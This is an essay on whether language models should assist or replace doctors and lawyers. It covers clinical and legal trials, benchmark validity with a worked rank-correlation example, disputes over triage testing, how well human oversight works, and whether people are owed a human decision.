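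Topol is more confident in AI for medical images than in AI for text. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026), he writes that language models are not ready for broad medical use, but describes a mammography trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists who used AI found about 30 per cent more breast cancers than those who did not. The trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether that would have done even better. Topol told Warr (2026), in *Healthcare Is AI's Hardest Test*, that he expects the combination of doctor and AI to perform best in the end, though he is less sure of this than he was in 2019.

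#### The same argument in law

Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, and the legal consultant Jen Leonard discussed Goh and colleagues' trial in the association's podcast episode *Can AI Replace Human Judgment?* Leonard asked what it would take for lawyers to give up "a little bit of the cognitive work" they enjoy if clients got better and faster help in return. McCormack recognised the doctors' reluctance from her own career. When she taught at Michigan, her students suggested an unusual motion, which she dismissed because "nobody does that". She then read the rule and found that it allowed the motion, which succeeded.

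The anecdote illustrates well how an expert can reject correct advice, but it is not evidence that a model would do better than a lawyer. McCormack had asked Claude to help design two randomised trials of legal decisions because she knew of nobody running such a trial. The later trials with law students tested whether a tool helped them, not whether it could replace them.

A trial of that kind would also need an agreed right answer, and competent lawyers often disagree, as they did over contract clauses in Ma and colleagues' experiment. If a model beat lawyers on such a task, the result might show only that the model agreed with the graders. McCormack and Leonard suggest using AI in eviction and consumer debt cases, where few people have a lawyer. Even these cases include some questions that usually have one right answer, such as whether a tenant has missed the deadline to respond, and others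 that may not, such as whether the tenant should accept the landlord's offer to settle.

### Metrics first

A claim that a model beats doctors depends on the quality of the test behind it. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa and colleagues, 2025) borrows a term from psychological testing: a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A written driving exam, for example, may measure how well people remember road signs but reveal little about how they drive in heavy rain. Alaa and colleagues object that researchers build medical benchmarks from licensing exam questions and then claim that a high-scoring model reasons like a physician. They argue that researchers can check such claims against real clinical data, and they found significant gaps when they did this with popular benchmarks.

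One simple check is to see whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as real work does. Suppose that a hospital tests five models on an exam and then on its own patients' records:

| Model | Rank on the exam | Rank on the hospital's records | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

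Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement, where n is the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 0.3

A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. With only five models, 0.3 could easily be due to chance, so the exam would give the hospital little help in choosing. If the hospital had chosen by exam score, it would have bought model A, which ranks only third on the hospital's own records.

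People who put metrics first think human review should be measured too. The value of requiring a doctor to check every answer depends on the share of errors that doctors catch, which hardly anyone has measured.

The dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how much a result can depend on the test. OpenAI launched this service for the public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it with cases written by clinicians and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports two attempts to replicate the finding and objects to how such tests work. On one case, changing only the required answer format moved a model's score between 0 and 100 per cent.

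Letting the models answer in ordinary prose did not settle the matter, because someone then has to assign each answer a level of urgency. If a model writes "see your doctor today, but go to hospital if your breathing gets worse", one grader may count this as urgent care and another as emergency care. The replication found that much of the apparent failure in natural conversation arose at this step. Its results strengthen the case for better measurement, but they also give less reason to expect that a more realistic test will automatically be more reliable.

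#### Targets and delays

A good metric can also stop being good once developers optimize for it. For instance, training on rubric scores can make answers more complete but less factual. A benchmark that passes Alaa and colleagues' check this year might fail it next year if developers train their models on similar questions, so someone would have to keep repeating the check.

One reply is to measure patient outcomes, which a model can't improve by writing longer answers. According to UC San Diego, researchers argued in *JAMA* in 2024 that regulators should judge medical AI by these outcomes. The researchers accept that this would be a heavy burden for companies and may be unnecessary for some uses. A clinic could also manipulate its outcome figures by sending its sickest patients elsewhere.

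Delay can also harm patients. Topol cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. If a tool could prevent 1 per cent of these cases, almost 8,000 more people would die or be permanently disabled for each year its release was delayed to perfect a benchmark. But a tool that increased the errors by 1 per cent would harm as many people, and without measurement nobody would know whether a tool was reducing errors or increasing them.

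A health service can avoid part of this dilemma by introducing the tool in randomly chosen clinics first and comparing their patients with those at the other clinics. The Kenyan trial shows that researchers can measure treatment failure while clinics use a system.

### Control first

Language models will still make errors however well they are tested, so supporters of human control ask who will be accountable for them. *Beyond the Exam*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes "ethical redlines", clinical decisions that must stay with people however capable the software becomes. On this view, performing like a physician is not enough to qualify a system for a physician's job, because it also matters "whether it can be held accountable like one".

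The AMA takes a similar position. "Physicians have to be in the loop," Whyte told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The association's new framework, which TechTarget describes in *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, reserves for physicians the responsibility for decisions that fit a patient's goals and gives them a say in which tasks need a physician's oversight. It is not meant to preserve every task that physicians do today.

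Some people defend human control on the grounds that a person will catch the model's errors. Others argue that people are owed a human decision, or at least reasons from someone responsible for the decision, even if the human makes more mistakes. Evidence about error rates bears more directly on the first argument than on the second.

#### Whether oversight works

The first reason is an empirical claim, and the trials with doctors give it mixed support. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm because the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm.

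The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) that automation bias impairs clinicians' judgement under pressure, and that heavy workloads leave them little time to check the AI's output, especially in poorly funded settings. A rule that relies on careful review may therefore protect patients least in the poorest clinics.

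Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A human reviewer can end up in this position, for example a doctor who has to sign a hundred machine-drafted letters in an hour. If a letter contains a mistake, the patient can sue the doctor who signed it, even though the doctor had no real chance of finding the mistake.

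Supporters of human control can accept all this and ask for better control. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency adopts the algorithm. A hospital could similarly test its reviewers with planted errors. It could also take responsibility for the workload it sets, instead of leaving the doctor to answer for it.

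Accountability does not require a person to review each answer. A legislature could make the developer pay for harm that an autonomous model causes, as manufacturers do for defective products. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) raises the possibility of licensing clinical AI. A regulator could then suspend the licence of a system that performed badly. Neither measure would satisfy someone who thinks a patient should be able to face the person who made the decision.

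#### Whether people are owed a human decision

Suppose a court has to decide whether a father may see his children, and software predicts the children's welfare slightly better than judges do. The father could accept that the software is more accurate and still object to letting it decide. He may want to explain himself to someone who understands what losing his children would mean, and who has to justify the decision to him. Greater accuracy would not answer his objection. Koenecke and colleagues likewise list damage to a judge's deliberative role as a risk separate from errors of judgement.

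European law recognises part of this claim. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that the usual reasons for preferring human decisions are weaker than they seem, since people can be biased and opaque too. He would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. His argument is strongest where human decisions are hurried, as in a three-minute eviction hearing that gives the tenant little chance to be heard. It is weaker where the decision depends on values, because calibration has to be checked against a correct outcome, which such decisions may lack.

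The right to reasons is a separate matter. A judge can give poor reasons, and a language model can write fluent reasons that do not describe how it reached its output. The father could check the model's text against the law and the facts of his case, but they would not be reasons that anyone had believed and acted on.

The strength of the claim to a human decision also depends on what is being decided. Few patients would feel wronged if software alone counted their blood cells, but many would if it alone decided that they should accept a shorter life in exchange for fewer side effects. A patient who prefers the more accurate model can waive a right to a human decision, whereas mandatory review subjects everyone to a human reviewer and that reviewer's errors.

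### People with no professional to ask

The argument so far depends on a doctor or lawyer being available. Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) studied members of the public using a model on their own. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), their randomised study had 1,298 participants and used the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

| Who assessed the medical scenarios | Relevant condition identified |
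|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% |
| Members of the public using the same models | fewer than 34.5% |
| Members of the public without AI | no worse than those using the models |

The models have since been replaced, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes this sort of failure to a "preformulation gap". In a test case, the relevant facts have already been selected, while a real patient may mention a headache and leave out a stiff neck. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

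This result weakens the case for putting accuracy first, because a model that gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time brought its users no measurable gain. A better model would help only if it also drew out the missing facts. Systems such as AMIE (Video) do ask questions, so the gap between performance with and without users may be smaller for them. The result best supports the metrics-first position, because the models' scores without users poorly predicted how people would do with them. Participants were free to question or ignore the model's answers, but they lacked the knowledge to use that control well.

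A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests the same thing. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians clearly distinguished the better chatbots from the worse, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. The laypeople also found ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand.

US law gives people no constitutional right to a lawyer in civil cases, and Koenecke and colleagues cite a finding that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with over 90 per cent of their substantial civil problems. The evidence on whether chatbots help these people is much weaker in law than in medicine. Charlotin's database records only failures, so it can't show whether people without lawyers do better or worse with a model than without one.

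#### Bad advice or none

The proper comparison is with what people would otherwise do, which may be to search the web, ask a friend or give up. Suppose that g people end up better off because of a chatbot, h people end up worse off, and the average harm is r times as large as the average benefit. The chatbot does more good than harm if

g > r × h

In an invented example, 1,000 tenants face eviction. Without help, 300 respond to the court in time. With a chatbot, 500 do, but 40 of the others follow its advice to stop paying rent and lose homes they could have kept. The gain, g, is 200 more timely responses, and the harm, h, is 40 lost homes, so the chatbot is worth having only if losing a home is less than five times as bad as a timely response is good. Many people would say it is far worse than that. If better safeguards reduced h to 4, the limit would rise from five times to 50.

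Bean and colleagues' result puts g near zero for the task they tested, so even a little harm would outweigh the benefit. A chatbot may still help in other ways, such as by explaining a test result before an appointment. Topol writes that there are no objective data yet on the benefits and harms of giving patients direct access to these systems. The calculation should also include harm to others, such as the employer and the tribunal in Deysel's case.

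Some people object to AI-only care for the poor even if it does more good than harm overall. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, expects such care to become medicine's "economy class", according to Emanuel and his co-authors. Rajiva Gupta, a physician in Gurgaon, writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that India must avoid AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. He would automate low-risk administration now and give AI more clinical tasks only after tests on Indian patients.

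The reply is that withholding the chatbot does not give anyone a doctor. Even American patients who have a doctor give up an average of two hours for a 20-minute visit, according to Next Big Idea Club's *The A.I. Will See You Now*, and the burden is greater for people on low incomes. Gupta's warning is strongest as a prediction about politics, because a government that can point to a free chatbot may face less pressure to pay for clinics or legal aid. If that happened, people would lose help they might otherwise have had, and comparing the chatbot with no help at all would overstate the chatbot's benefit.

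### Disagreements of fact and of value

Research could settle some of these disputes, at least in principle. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence.

| Question | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does a model alone cause less severe harm than a model with a reviewer? | A randomised trial with real patients that counts severe harm separately |
| Does a benchmark predict performance in practice? | A comparison of its rankings with results in clinics or law firms |
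| Do people without a lawyer do better with a chatbot? | A trial that follows their cases to the end |
| How many extra errors is a human decision worth? | A judgement of value |
| How much benefit to many people justifies serious harm to a few? | A judgement of value |
| May people who cannot afford a professional receive a lower standard of care? | A judgement of value, informed by what they would get otherwise |

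The factual disputes may last for years because severe errors are rare. Suppose a model with a reviewer severely harms 1 patient in 1,000, and the model alone harms 1 in 2,000. A trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Until someone runs a trial that large, both sides can cite smaller studies that don't settle the question.

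Suppose the trial showed that the model alone caused less harm. People who wanted a reviewer only to catch errors would then have to give up the review requirement for that task. Those who believe that patients are owed a human decision could accept the result and keep the doctor, but they would have to defend a policy that, in this example, severely harms 50 more patients in every 100,000.
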